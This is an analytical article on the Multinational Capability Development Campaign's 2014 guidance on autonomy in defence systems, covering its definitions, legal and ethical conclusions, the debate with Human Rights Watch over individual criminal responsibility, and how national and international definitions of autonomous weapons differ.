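# The Multinational Capability Development Campaign and its 2014 guidance on autonomy in defence systems

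## Origins of the Campaign and its 2013–14 autonomy project

The Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC, or the Campaign) is a military cooperation programme led by the United States Joint Staff. Allied and partner states, NATO and the European Union take part. Members work on problems that arise when their forces operate together and look for "non-materiel" solutions, meaning changes in doctrine, organisation, training or policy rather than new equipment. Typical products are planning guides, handbooks and written concepts.

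One project in the Campaign's first cycle, 2013–14, dealt with autonomy, roughly the ability of machines to carry out tasks without a person directing each step. NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT), which develops the alliance's future concepts and capabilities from Norfolk, Virginia, led the work. The project's public result, "Policy Guidance: Autonomy in Defence Systems" (the 2014 guidance), is dated 29 October 2014 and advises defence ministries on definitions, law, ethics and military use. Very few governments had published their own policies on the subject by then.

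### From experiments to a development programme

The Campaign grew out of the Multinational Experiment series, which US Joint Forces Command began in 2001. The command developed and tested new concepts for all the American armed forces, and the series extended this work to allies. The experiments were large staff exercises in which officers from several countries tested planning methods and software on an imagined crisis. About 50 people took part in the first, and several hundred in the fourth, in early 2006.

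Multinational Experiment 4 ran from 27 February to 17 March 2006 and brought together Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States and ACT. Its subject was "effects-based operations", in which a coalition starts from the effects it wants to produce and then combines diplomatic, informational, military and economic means to produce them. The scenario was set in Afghanistan and used real background data but fictional forces and events, according to *Monikansallisten ja kansallisten suorituskykyjen kehittäminen Multinational Experiment -kehittämisharjoituksissa* (Toveri, Jäämeri and Viita-aho, 2006), an account of Finland's part in the series. The participants divided the development work. Germany, for instance, worked on a shared base of knowledge about the crisis area, Canada on getting information to the right people, and Australia on a way for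 military staffs to plan with civilian agencies.

The exercise had two headquarters. NATO staff formed one in Turkey, and the eight countries formed a coalition headquarters whose members worked over a network from five countries. According to Toveri and colleagues, the organisers chose this arrangement so that Finland, Sweden and Australia, which were not NATO members at the time, could take a full part in a multinational staff. The Campaign later took a similar interest in coalitions wider than NATO.

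Toveri and colleagues put the size of the exercise at over 600 people, while *Multinational force tests collaboration*, an April 2006 news report in Route Fifty, puts it at about 800. The report also quotes an American technical lead on "600-plus distributed users" of the network, so the two figures may count different groups.

Preparation took more than a year and a half and over 120 planning and working meetings around the world. Finland had to conclude information-exchange agreements with all the other participating countries, and the last were not signed until autumn 2005. At the end, Toveri and colleagues judged the planning concept workable in its overall structure but far from finished. They thought Finland could make only limited use of it in national planning unless it was developed further.

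The Joint Staff's J7 directorate, which is responsible for joint force development, set up the Campaign in 2013 to turn promising concepts into something that forces could use. Robinson (2018), in *Born Multinational*, explains that the older series had concentrated on concept development and, above all, experimentation. The Campaign kept the multinational teams and these methods, but also let teams borrow from systems engineering or from business techniques for improving processes. Each team was supposed to identify a specific gap in what coalitions could do and deliver a product that filled it.

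Robinson's main argument for working this way is that a team drawn from several countries can deal with their differences at the start. If the United States develops a procedure alone and then offers it to its partners, accommodating their views may take a lot of effort. The team's members also share the cost. The argument is plausible, but Robinson was working on a Campaign project when the article appeared, and the article gives no figures for its claims about speed and savings. The finished projects it lists produced mostly frameworks, guides and recommendations. Robinson says several had useful results but names no armed force that had changed its practice because of one.

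### How the Campaign works

The fullest public descriptions of the Campaign's procedures date from its 2017–18 cycle. Robinson mentions that the organisers had by then improved how they handled proposals, quality control and internal documentation, so the first cycle may have differed in detail.

Three bodies run the programme. An executive steering group of senior officers or officials, one from each member, sets its direction. Below it, national directors manage the daily work and make sure their governments supply the people and resources they promised. A secretariat coordinates the programme and answers enquiries. The United States administers the programme. According to the Campaign's *Closing the Gaps in Multinational Operation*, an overview written to attract new participants, J7 designates the chair of the steering group, its own branch head chairs the national directors, and the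 United States staffs the secretariat.

Members join either as contributors or as observers. Contributors plan and carry out the work, supply experts, facilities or money, and have full access to activities and products. Observers follow the programme without committing resources and do not receive the same benefits. States and international organisations apply in writing to the chair of the steering group, who circulates the application under a "silence procedure". The applicant is admitted without a vote unless a member objects by the deadline, usually 30 days.

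The campaign runs in 24-month cycles. The first six months are for analysing requirements and planning, the next 16 for carrying out the projects and producing results, and the last two for approval. If the first cycle followed this timetable from January 2013, its production phase would have ended in October 2014, the month the autonomy guidance appeared.

Members propose the problems, and whoever proposes a project has to recruit others to work on it. Robinson describes this as the basic method of selection, in which a project goes ahead if it attracts enough interest and resources. Each project therefore reflects the interests of the members who signed up for it, who may be a minority. Contributors can also bring in specialists from universities, companies and public bodies at home, which gives a small team access to expertise that a military staff may lack.

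The Campaign's products are not binding. In the preface to *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, Kuptel and Williams (2014) describe the guidance as a recommendation for states and international organisations to consider, and add that it does not necessarily reflect the official views of any of them. Members may adopt, adapt, cite or ignore a product, and approving it within the Campaign does not oblige them to change national policy.

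### The autonomy project

Autonomous weapons became a subject of international diplomacy while the project was under way. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense had issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The following spring a coalition of non-governmental organisations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, began to press for a ban on weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. Wareham (2013), in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, counted about 65 campaigners from 30 organisations at the coalition's London conference on 22 April 2013. States discussed the issue in Geneva on 13–16 May 2014, at the first expert meeting on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots,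 in its year-end review *2014* (2014), put attendance at 86 states and noted that the meeting took no decisions. In a report that same month, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) identified only two states with publicly available national policies on autonomous weapon systems, the United States and the United Kingdom.

The project's formal title, "Role of Autonomous Systems in Gaining Operational Access", was narrower than this debate. Operational access is the military term for getting forces into a contested area and being able to act there. In a much broader problem statement, the team said that coalitions needed a better understanding of autonomous systems, more interoperability between them, and guidance on developing, using and defending against them. The project's scope included weapons as well as navigation, sensor management and information processing on crewed and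 uncrewed vehicles.

The Campaign then consisted of 19 nations, NATO and the EU. Seven of those nations contributed to the autonomy project: Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Poland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the EU were observers, although Kuptel and Williams credit the Netherlands with a substantial contribution. The other nine nations had no formal part in the project. Because Austria, Finland and Switzerland were outside NATO, the result was not a statement of alliance policy, despite ACT's leadership.

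The team divided its research into five studies.

| Study | Lead | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | ACT | What "autonomy" means |
| Law | Switzerland | Legal issues, mainly those of weapon systems with autonomous capability |
| Human factors and ethics | United States and ACT | Future ethical, organisational and psychological implications |
| Military operations | ACT | Operational benefits and challenges |
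| Technology | Czech Republic | Main technical developments and obstacles |

ACT led or co-led three of the five. The two people named in the guidance as representatives of its authors also came from ACT: Lieutenant Colonel Artur Kuptel, ACT's national director in the Campaign, and Andrew Williams, its lead analyst.

Williams later described the method of the definitional study in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems* (2015), the book that grew out of the project. The study began with a search for recurring themes in existing literature, mostly public documents. Williams used these themes to build a typology, an ordered breakdown of the components that different writers treat as parts of autonomy. Williams revised the first findings after specialists examined them at several workshops.

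Earlier definitions had required a machine to display a whole set of characteristics, such as reasoning, adaptation and learning, before its behaviour counted as autonomous. Workshop participants preferred a looser test, so the final wording lists behaviours that autonomous functioning "may include", and Williams explains that any one of them is enough. Revising the definition in workshops was a reasonable way to find wording that specialists from several countries could accept, but it could not show whether officials who had not attended would apply the definition consistently.

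For the legal study the project assembled a group of lawyers. One of them, the Swiss military magistrate Roberta Arnold, sets out the group's five questions in another chapter of the book:

- whether weaponised systems with autonomous capabilities are lawful in themselves;
- whether armed forces may lawfully use them in combat;
- whether states may use them for law enforcement and self-defence;
- when a state is responsible for harm that they cause;
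- when an individual is criminally responsible for such harm.

The group confined itself to international law because national rules on matters such as privacy, licensing and product liability differed too much between countries for a common study. It considered policing and self-defence as well as combat, so it had to deal with human rights law alongside the law of armed conflict. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack a person because that person is an enemy combatant, while human rights law permits deadly force only in response to what the person is doing. A machine that selects targets under human rights law would therefore have the harder task of judging behaviour and immediate danger.

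The public record contains less about who took part. In the guidance, Kuptel and Williams call the legal panel internationally recognised but do not list its members. In the acknowledgements to the 2015 book, Williams and Scharre thank eleven people by name, including Patrick Lin, who writes on the ethics of military technology, but do not say who belonged to the original project and who reviewed the book from outside. Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine officer and legal scholar who contributed a chapter on NATO's targeting process, is known to have taken part.

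A separate volume, the MCDC Autonomous Systems Proceedings report, contains the detailed findings, records of the workshops and seminars, the full legal analysis and the list of references. Kuptel and Williams left all citations out of the guidance for clarity and referred readers to the proceedings, giving an e-mail address at the Campaign's secretariat. No copy of the proceedings appears to be freely available online. Williams's own study report, *Typological Analysis: Autonomous Systems* (2014), is similarly hard to find, and the book's reference to it gives no web address.

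The guidance is difficult to check because it gives no sources for its statements about military benefits, legal conclusions and ethical risks, and the document that should support them is hard to obtain. The 2015 book provides some of the missing support. Williams's chapter reproduces much of the definitional analysis with references, but Arnold's covers only one of the five legal questions in depth, the responsibility of states.

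## What the October 2014 guidance says

Kuptel and Williams addressed the guidance to senior leaders in defence ministries, industry and universities. It covers air, land and sea but not space or cyberspace, though Kuptel and Williams acknowledged that both are important. It concentrates on problems that policymakers should address within five years, though many of the issues it raises would arise only in later decades. Kuptel and Williams expected machines with autonomous capabilities to become a permanent part of military operations. They also expected adversaries, including non-state groups, to adopt these machines because the technology would be common in civilian life and fairly cheap.

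### Autonomous functions and human control

In the guidance, a machine or program functions autonomously when it completes a task without human intervention and its behaviour results from its programming interacting with its surroundings. That behaviour may include reasoning, solving problems, adapting to unexpected situations, directing itself and learning. An automated function also needs no human intervention, but its inputs, rules and outputs are fixed, so people can largely predict what it will do. A supply vehicle that drives through a preset list of coordinates would be performing an automated function. If the vehicle found a bridge closed and worked out another route, it would be functioning autonomously.

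The boundary is less sharp than this example suggests, because route-planning software may also follow fixed rules and produce the same answer whenever it has the same map. The guidance sets no threshold for how much a machine's behaviour must vary to count as adaptation, so anyone applying the definition has to decide.

The definition applies to functions because Kuptel and Williams hold that no machine is literally autonomous. The word means "self-governing", and they reserve true autonomy for sentient and intelligent creatures. A machine can at most show "autonomous-like" behaviour in particular functions, such as navigation or fuel management, relative to a given level of human control and situation.

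Kuptel and Williams see two dangers in the phrase "autonomous system". Some readers will take it literally and either misuse it or become needlessly cautious. Others will not know which functions it refers to, since a large system may have millions. The phrase also singles out one feature of a machine. They compare it to calling a vehicle "radio-enabled", a description that may have been useful when radios were new but is uninformative now that nearly every military vehicle has one.

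Kuptel and Williams therefore advise against trying to define "autonomous system". They recommend that policymakers discuss the level of human control that is necessary and possible over a machine, who is accountable for it, and what type of decision people are handing over. They would prefer to drop the phrase, but considered this impractical because it was already so common. They recommend that officials attach an explanation based on the definition to their documents, presentations and speeches.

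The guidance still uses "autonomous systems", including in its recommendations. This is a problem in the legal chapter, which reaches conclusions about "autonomous weapon systems" without defining the term. A reader cannot tell whether those conclusions cover a missile-defence gun that fires at incoming rockets, a drone that searches for human targets, or both. The preferred alternative is also incomplete, because Kuptel and Williams recommend in the human factors chapter that states pursue an agreed standard for expressing the level of human control, but do not propose a scale.

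### Military benefits and trade-offs

Kuptel and Williams try to isolate what autonomy contributes apart from the absence of a crew or the presence of weapons, which debate at the time often confused with autonomy. An operator who sets goals instead of giving detailed instructions has less work, gets less tired and may be able to manage several vehicles at once. A machine that can replan after losing its data link or receiving new intelligence is more likely to survive and finish its mission. Software can also process information much faster than people, which matters when a target is available only briefly.

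Another benefit is that system managers might control swarms of drones that would otherwise need a trained pilot for each aircraft. Forces could run a machine's own algorithms in a simulator, which would make training realistic and expose faults before an operation. Autonomy also extends the reach and endurance of uncrewed vehicles.

Some of these gains have related drawbacks. For example, more autonomy reduces the number of real-time commands a vehicle needs but may increase its dependence on data from other sensors and units. Kuptel and Williams think planners can weigh these drawbacks only for a specific system and task, and they describe four general trade-offs.

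The most important balance is between human and machine control. The right balance depends on the type of decision, the command relationship between person and machine, the operating environment, the consequences of a wrong decision and the military benefit of delegating the decision to the machine. On the same aircraft, a function that picks the most efficient engine setting could therefore need a very different level of human control from one that picks a target.

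Optimality can conflict with resilience. Engineers usually tune algorithms for situations they have modelled and tested, and a finely tuned algorithm may cope badly with one they did not anticipate. Efficiency can similarly conflict with responsiveness, because a machine that saves computing effort by following its plan may be slow to change the plan when circumstances change. The last trade-off is between centralisation and distribution. Moving decisions from a control station to the vehicles can speed up their reactions, but it weakens the commander's central control over them.

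Kuptel and Williams deliberately leave cost off their list of benefits. They found very little rigorous analysis of whether autonomy saves money, and they note that many recent deployments of uncrewed systems needed more people than foreseen to process data and oversee and maintain the machines. They recommend evaluating each system over its whole life and comparing it with several alternatives. They are not entirely consistent in this caution, since they also promise savings in training from simpler skill requirements, and the ethics chapter lists lower cost among the possible benefits.

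### The legal conclusions

The project's panel of lawyers found no rule of international law that specifically prohibits autonomous functions in weapons. In their view, states may delegate military tasks to machines that people can use in full compliance with existing law. In armed conflict, that law includes the rules of distinction (directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives), proportionality (avoiding civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage) and precaution (taking feasible steps to spare civilians). Each state must review new weapons to make sure they can meet these requirements in practice.

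The panel asks whether commanders and operators were reasonably justified in using such a weapon in that particular environment. The law does not demand perfection, but states must take all feasible precautions against mistakes. The panel adds that commanders and operators "must fully understand" how the machine will respond to battlefield situations. This is a demanding condition for machines that, under the guidance's definition, may learn and adapt to the unexpected. Kuptel and Williams do not explain how much uncertainty a commander may accept.

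Where human rights law applies, as in policing, a machine would have to judge how dangerous a person was and when milder means had been exhausted. The panel expected weapons without these abilities to cause human rights violations unless human operators were appropriately involved.

The panel concluded that the existing principles of state responsibility appear adequate. A state remains responsible for harm that its machines cause, and if it was negligent or reckless, it generally cannot escape responsibility by pleading ignorance of a fault. The lawyers thought that injured people and states would have more trouble finding a court able to give them a remedy, but the same is true of harm from conventional weapons. They therefore saw no need for a special treaty on state responsibility.

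That conclusion does not reject every possible treaty on autonomous weapons. The panel also recommended that states work towards shared norms on how these machines must perform to comply with the law, and it did not rule out such norms becoming binding one day.

### The dispute over individual responsibility

Campaigners for a ban had concentrated on whether anyone could be punished. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes a "responsibility gap" in cases where a fully autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully. The commander may not have been able to foresee or stop the attack. The programmer cannot predict every decision the machine will make in a complex battle, and would be guilty of a war crime only if they had intended the unlawful act. Manufacturers are rarely held responsible for how armies use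 their weapons, and few civilian victims of war could afford to sue one in a foreign court. Punishing the machine would not deter it or satisfy its victims.

Five months before the guidance appeared, Bonnie Docherty raised this problem at the first CCW expert meeting in Human Rights Watch's *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts* (2014). Docherty accepted that a person who intentionally used such a weapon to commit a war crime could presumably be prosecuted, but considered it a harder and more likely case that a machine would unexpectedly commit an unlawful act. In *Chatham House conference*, its account of a February 2014 meeting in London, the Stop Killer Robots coalition similarly doubted that courts would hold commanders liable for war crimes if an unintended technical failure could be blamed.

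Kuptel and Williams acknowledge this concern without naming its proponents. The panel responds that machines have no free will or culpability and are tools that people program, deploy and approve for use, much like existing weapons. It considers weapons without any human direction, supervision or oversight very unlikely. Operators and commanders therefore remain criminally responsible for breaches they commit or order through a machine. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors also answer for breaches they fail to prevent, report or prosecute.

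This answer is convincing when someone intended the harm or disregarded a known danger. Human Rights Watch conceded in 2012 that command responsibility would probably cover a commander who knew that a weapon might act unlawfully against civilians and recklessly deployed it.

It does not resolve Docherty's case. The panel requires criminal intent for individual responsibility, and a machine could unexpectedly attack civilians without anyone having had that intent. Command responsibility does not cover such an attack either, because it makes a superior liable for a subordinate's crime, and machines cannot commit crimes if, as the panel says, they are incapable of culpability. The doctrine would still apply if a human subordinate used the machine to commit a crime.

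Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (April 2015) makes this objection and adds three more. A commander must have known, or had reason to know, that the crime was likely, and it is unclear whether one machine's error would put commanders on notice about others of the same model. The commander must also have failed to prevent or punish the act, but nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too quickly for anyone to stop it. The commander must also have had effective control, which a lost communications link or a programming error could remove. Human Rights Watch argues that treating the machine as an ordinary weapon would not help, because the operator would still be unlikely to have foreseen the deaths.

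The panel's position is stronger against the claim that autonomy creates an entirely new kind of gap, because a conventional missile can also go astray and kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime. The two sides were also partly discussing different machines. Human Rights Watch excludes weapons if an operator can effectively review and veto each strike, whereas the panel assumed some human direction or supervision. The size of the gap therefore depends on how often armed forces use machines whose individual attacks nobody reviews and whose errors nobody could reasonably foresee.

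Kuptel and Williams partly concede the point in the ethics chapter. They write that it will be harder to determine who is responsible for a malfunction with autonomous systems than with traditional ones, and they ask policymakers to divide responsibility clearly among designers, commanders and operators. Their legal recommendations include building in ways to audit machines and retain their data. Such records could help investigators establish who did what, but they could not supply the intent that a criminal conviction requires.

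The panel had left national law aside, so it did not examine civil claims. Human Rights Watch did so for the United States and found that the armed forces and their contractors have broad immunity. It also rejected no-fault compensation as a substitute for accountability, because paying victims would not punish anyone. There was little disagreement about state responsibility, and Human Rights Watch accepted that it would be relatively easy to hold the state using the weapon responsible.

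Later negotiations have kept the principle that people are responsible for what machines do, and have focused more on preventing unforeseen attacks. The *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the UN group of governmental experts on these weapons (GGE on LAWS), states that nobody can transfer responsibility to machines and calls for a responsible human chain of command. It would also prohibit weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. That rule could narrow the gap by making it unlawful in itself to decide to deploy an unpredictable weapon. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the principle on responsibility but insisted that real accountability depends on meaningful human control.

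States still disagree about whether existing law is enough. In March 2026, a Reuters report in ThePrint listed Russia and the United States among the states that considered it sufficient and opposed new binding rules. At a review conference that November, CCW states agreed to start drafting an instrument on the use of autonomous weapons but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

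### Ethical risks and benefits

The ethics chapter divides the issues into malfunction, misuse, unintended consequences and benefits. A malfunction is an action inconsistent with the machine's intended function, such as attacking a person it should have recognised as a civilian. Kuptel and Williams also discuss harm that an attacker foresees but does not intend. They want people to keep control of these judgements until machines can make them reliably, which they considered far beyond the technology of 2014.

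Misuse means intentionally using a machine for something it was not designed to do. Kuptel and Williams place the objection to machines "deciding" to kill under misuse and give three reasons for it. A machine has no right to life and therefore no right of self-defence that could justify killing. It acts for its human controllers and cannot be an agent of the state in the way a soldier is. Many people also believe that human dignity permits only a human being to kill another intentionally.

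The guidance tentatively replies that some of the concern might disappear if a machine's apparent decision could be traced to an operator or commander, and it calls for closer study and public debate. The classification is odd, however, because a weapon designed to select and kill people is doing what its designers intended when it does so. The objection is to the design itself, so preventing misuse would not address it.

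A related disagreement is whether the objection is also a legal one. Some people hold that machines deciding to kill people would offend the dictates of public conscience, and the guidance describes this view as an "ethical" reservation. The phrase "dictates of public conscience" comes from the Martens Clause, a provision in several treaties that protects people in situations no specific rule covers. Stop Killer Robots had argued earlier in 2014 that the clause has legal force and supports a ban, though it acknowledged that the clause's precise meaning is disputed.

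Kuptel and Williams point out that a machine cannot refuse an unlawful order as a soldier can. They suggest technical constraints to prevent illegal use, approval from higher authority for certain tasks, strong cyber security and measures against uncontrolled proliferation. These concerns also apply to unarmed machines, since someone could send a self-driving truck into a crowd.

The unintended consequences include wars that start more easily because fewer soldiers are at risk. Adversaries might also turn on civilians if destroying machines did little to weaken a country's will to fight. Recipients of humanitarian aid might fear the machines that deliver it, and military professionals might lose skills and come to value courage less.

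On the other hand, machines might distinguish targets more accurately than people and would not attack out of fear or anger. Human Rights Watch accepts that the absence of these emotions has some merit, but argues that machines would also lack compassion, which can restrain a soldier from killing even when the law permits it. Kuptel and Williams also suggest that states might be readier to stop a genocide if they could send machines. Both this benefit and the feared increase in wars would result from a lower risk to a state's own troops. The guidance presents both effects only as possibilities and gives no way to estimate which would be larger.

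### People, public debate and future work

In the chapter on human factors, Kuptel and Williams advise designers to consider how a machine will appear to people who have never seen it and may not share a language with its operators. A bomb-disposal robot that looks like a toy could attract children, and an armed medical vehicle could frighten people away in a disaster area. They also warn that operators may lose track of what a machine is doing, especially when several teams of people and machines meet at the boundary of their operations. Coalition partners need to know which functions are autonomous and which decisions each nation leaves to its machines. Armed forces should adapt their training and organisation accordingly.

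The guidance's main recommendation for public debate is openness. Policymakers should discuss weapons before critical headlines force them to respond, and should also explain the technology's non-military and non-lethal uses. Kuptel and Williams also call for awareness campaigns to "correctly inform" the public. Better information could reduce confusion about the machines' capabilities, but it would not settle the moral disagreement about whether machines should kill.

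The guidance names five priorities for research:

- new ways of using machines with autonomous capabilities in operations;
- ways of countering such machines, since jamming their communications may no longer work, a subject that the Campaign took up in a later project;
- cyber attack and defence, which the guidance had left out;
- effects on the character of war and on tactics, including the use of swarms;
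- effects on command and control as decisions move away from central headquarters.

The guidance closes with four principles that Kuptel and Williams expected to remain valid as the technology changed. Commanders will stay responsible for the machines under their command, and operators and designers will sometimes share that responsibility. Developers should therefore always provide a level of human control that people can adjust to the military situation and the risk, and should make systems auditable. Kuptel and Williams believed that responsibility would naturally limit how far forces extended autonomous functions. That limit is probably weaker where commanders do not expect to be held liable for an unforeseen failure.

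The second principle is to judge development and use by risk and by compliance with the law and with public and ethical expectations. The third is to bring engineers, lawyers, ethicists and human factors specialists together from the start of development. The fourth is international cooperation and transparent development, through conferences, multinational research programmes and published, publicly funded research.

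## The 2015 book and how its definition of autonomy compares with others

In 2015, ACT published *Autonomous Systems*, the book that grew out of the project, as the second volume in a series on innovation in military capability. Williams and Scharre brought together members of the original team and several new writers, including a philosopher from the US Military Academy at West Point and researchers from the RAND Corporation. The 13 chapters range from ethics and law to optical sensors and simulation. According to a disclaimer at the front, the opinions are the contributors' own and not necessarily NATO's. The book therefore has no more official force than the guidance, even though ACT is a NATO command and its head wrote the foreword.

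Paul Scharre, who wrote the book's opening chapter, worked in the Office of the US Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013 and led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09. His chapter follows the directive in treating an autonomous weapon as one that picks its own targets, and Mark Roorda's chapter on NATO uses almost the directive's exact words. Andrew Williams's chapter instead develops the guidance's definition, which depends on how a machine arrives at its behaviour. The same weapon can be autonomous under one definition but not the other.

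### Williams on terms and scales

Williams's chapter explains the reasoning behind the guidance's definition. It first separates terms that writers often confuse. A Predator drone has nobody aboard but depends on a large ground crew, so the aircraft is unmanned while the system is not. "System" can mean anything from a microchip to a national air defence network, so calling a system autonomous means little unless the speaker explains where the system ends. Williams argues that no defence system is autonomous as a whole, because people control some part of it. Giving a drone more autonomy moves control from one part of the system to another.

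Williams defines an automatic process as one that uses fixed rules to turn a limited set of inputs into predictable outputs, and an autonomous process as one that will not always produce the same output from the same inputs and conditions. This definition of autonomy is stricter than the guidance's wording and would exclude much route-planning software.

In a footnote, Williams considers a related objection that if engineers know the probability of every output, an autonomous process might be only a very complicated automatic one. Williams replies that truly self-governing machines would have to learn and adapt, which would make their individual actions unpredictable even if their overall behaviour was predictable. That may be true of future machines, but it does not help an official classify a machine that adapts without learning. Williams also thinks the distinction between automatic and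 autonomous matters mainly for understanding what autonomy is, and is almost irrelevant to deciding how much human control a machine needs.

The chapter then reviews attempts to measure autonomy in levels. The simplest use a single scale. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's well-known version has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Policymakers can easily understand such a scale, but it does not specify which of a machine's functions it describes. The distance between levels also has no meaning, so a machine at level 6 is not twice as autonomous as one at level 3.

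Other scales give separate scores for stages of a task, such as observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Engineers can use them to compare designs, but the result depends on how they divide up the functions, and it is unclear how to rate a machine overall if it scores high on one stage and low on another. A framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology breaks a mission into sub-tasks, scores each for complexity, difficulty of the environment and human involvement, and combines the scores. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy because a system could occupy several at the same stage of a mission. It wanted designers to concentrate on dividing work between people and computers.

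Williams also tried to describe an autonomous agent directly, listing seven elements: goals, sensing, interpreting, reasoning about options, deciding, evaluating results and adapting. The workshop that discussed the list reached no consensus. Most definitions fitted animals as well as machines, so computer scientists at the workshops suggested the reference to computer programming that appears in the final wording.

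Williams proposes the phrase "autonomous functioning in a system", or "system with autonomous functions" when referring to a particular machine. This wording at least prompts the reader to ask which functions are meant. However, Williams criticises the phrase "system with autonomous capabilities" for implying that a system possesses autonomy as a quality, and "system with autonomous functions" has the same grammar. The book also kept "autonomous systems" in its title, which supports Williams's view that the term was too common to remove.

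### Scharre's three dimensions

Scharre argues that people use "autonomy" for three different things, and that a machine can vary in each of them independently.

- **The command relationship between human and machine.** A semi-autonomous machine stops and waits for a person before continuing. A supervised one carries on by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a fully autonomous one, nobody can intervene.
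- **The sophistication of the machine's decisions.** Scharre describes a range from "automatic" devices such as tripwires, through "automated" ones such as programmable thermostats, to "autonomous" ones that learn or behave in ways their code does not directly reveal. There are no clear boundaries between these categories.
- **The type of decision.** A landmine and a toaster both work through simple switches without human supervision, but a mistake by the landmine is far more dangerous.

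A more intelligent machine is therefore not necessarily under less human control. A sophisticated program might only advise a pilot, while a crude mine acts alone. Scharre concludes that asking when machines will reach "full autonomy" is meaningless, and that people should ask which tasks a machine performs and what its operators can do about each one.

These dimensions also help explain why official definitions disagree. Williams's distinction between automated and autonomous functions depends mostly on the sophistication of the machine. The US directive largely leaves out sophistication and combines the other two dimensions, since its definition depends on whether a person intervenes in one type of decision, selecting and attacking a target.

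### The official definitions

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...", the Federation of American Scientists reported when the directive appeared. The definition also covered weapons that operators could override, as long as the weapons needed no further human input to attack.

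The Pentagon replaced that version on 25 January 2023. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a copy of the department's announcement, the core of the directive did not change. The department updated it because of new technology, changes in the department's structure and a different security environment.

A larger revision may follow. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of shortening tests or limiting commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. It is unclear whether the department met the early September deadline.

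Analysts disagree about whether the definition needs to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This is the boundary problem Williams had described, because software that selects targets for many weapons may not fit a definition written for one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing terms instead.

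The UK Ministry of Defence used to set a much higher threshold. Its definition required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and to choose its own course of action without depending on human oversight. No existing machine met this definition. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, pointed out in *Shifting definitions?* (2018) that the ministry could promise not to develop autonomous weapons without limiting its work on any real weapon. In 2017, a House of Lords committee had asked the government to align the definition with those of other countries.

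In 2022 the government dropped the language about understanding intent, according to *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, a statement by the British campaigners UNA-UK. The new policy instead calls unacceptable any system that identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The campaigners welcomed the change but complained that the phrase could mean almost anything.

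*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects 12 definitions from states and international organisations. The Red Cross definition of 2016 is close to the American one. It covers any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning it can select and attack targets without human intervention. NATO's definition is closer to Williams's. It says an automated system follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, while an autonomous system uses acquired knowledge and a changing awareness of the situation to decide how to reach its goals, and may be unpredictable.

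### One weapon, several verdicts

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that had been in service for years when the book appeared, shows how much these differences matter. After launch, it searches a wide area for enemy radars, then dives into one that matches its target parameters and destroys it. Scharre mentions it as an exception to the general rule that a person chooses each specific target.

On Scharre's first dimension, the Harpy acts without a person approving its target. Its decisions are fairly simple, since it compares a signal with stored parameters, but choosing a target is among the most serious types of decision a machine can make. The table applies the official definitions to this description.

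| Definition | What it depends on | Is the Harpy autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Whether the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Yes |
| Red Cross, 2016 | Whether it selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |
| The 2014 guidance | Whether its behaviour goes beyond fixed inputs, rules and outputs | Disputed |
| NATO | Whether it decides from acquired knowledge and awareness of a changing situation | Probably not |
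| UK, before 2022 | Whether it understands higher-level intent | No |
| UK, 2022 | Whether human involvement suits the context | Depends on how forces use it |

The guidance's definition leads to a disagreement within the book. In chapter 5, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof adopts that definition and counts the Harpy as autonomous because it finds and attacks radars independently. But the Harpy matches signals to stored parameters, which looks like following a fixed rule, and Williams thought that most defence systems then called autonomous would be better described as automatic.

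Crootof's other examples show how small the difference between automated and autonomous weapons can be. Crootof classes a landmine with a tripwire as automated and a sea mine that releases a torpedo when a ship passes as autonomous. Both wait for a trigger and then act. The torpedo must still find its target, which may justify the distinction, but the guidance has no threshold for deciding whether that makes the mine autonomous.

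The Harpy also shows how a definition can serve a government's interests. China bought the weapon and has reportedly produced its own version. In 2018 it told other states that lethal autonomous weapons should be defined by five characteristics, including being impossible to stop and learning to exceed human expectations. A Harpy that follows stored parameters does not learn, so a ban based on this definition would not cover it.

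### Can a treaty avoid defining autonomous systems?

Williams repeats the guidance's advice not to define "autonomous system". An obvious objection is that a treaty must identify what it covers so that its parties can tell whether they are complying. Taddeo and Blanchard note that 30 states had reportedly endorsed a pre-emptive ban by August 2020, and argue that without a shared understanding it is hard to identify which weapons to ban, let alone enforce a ban. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems.

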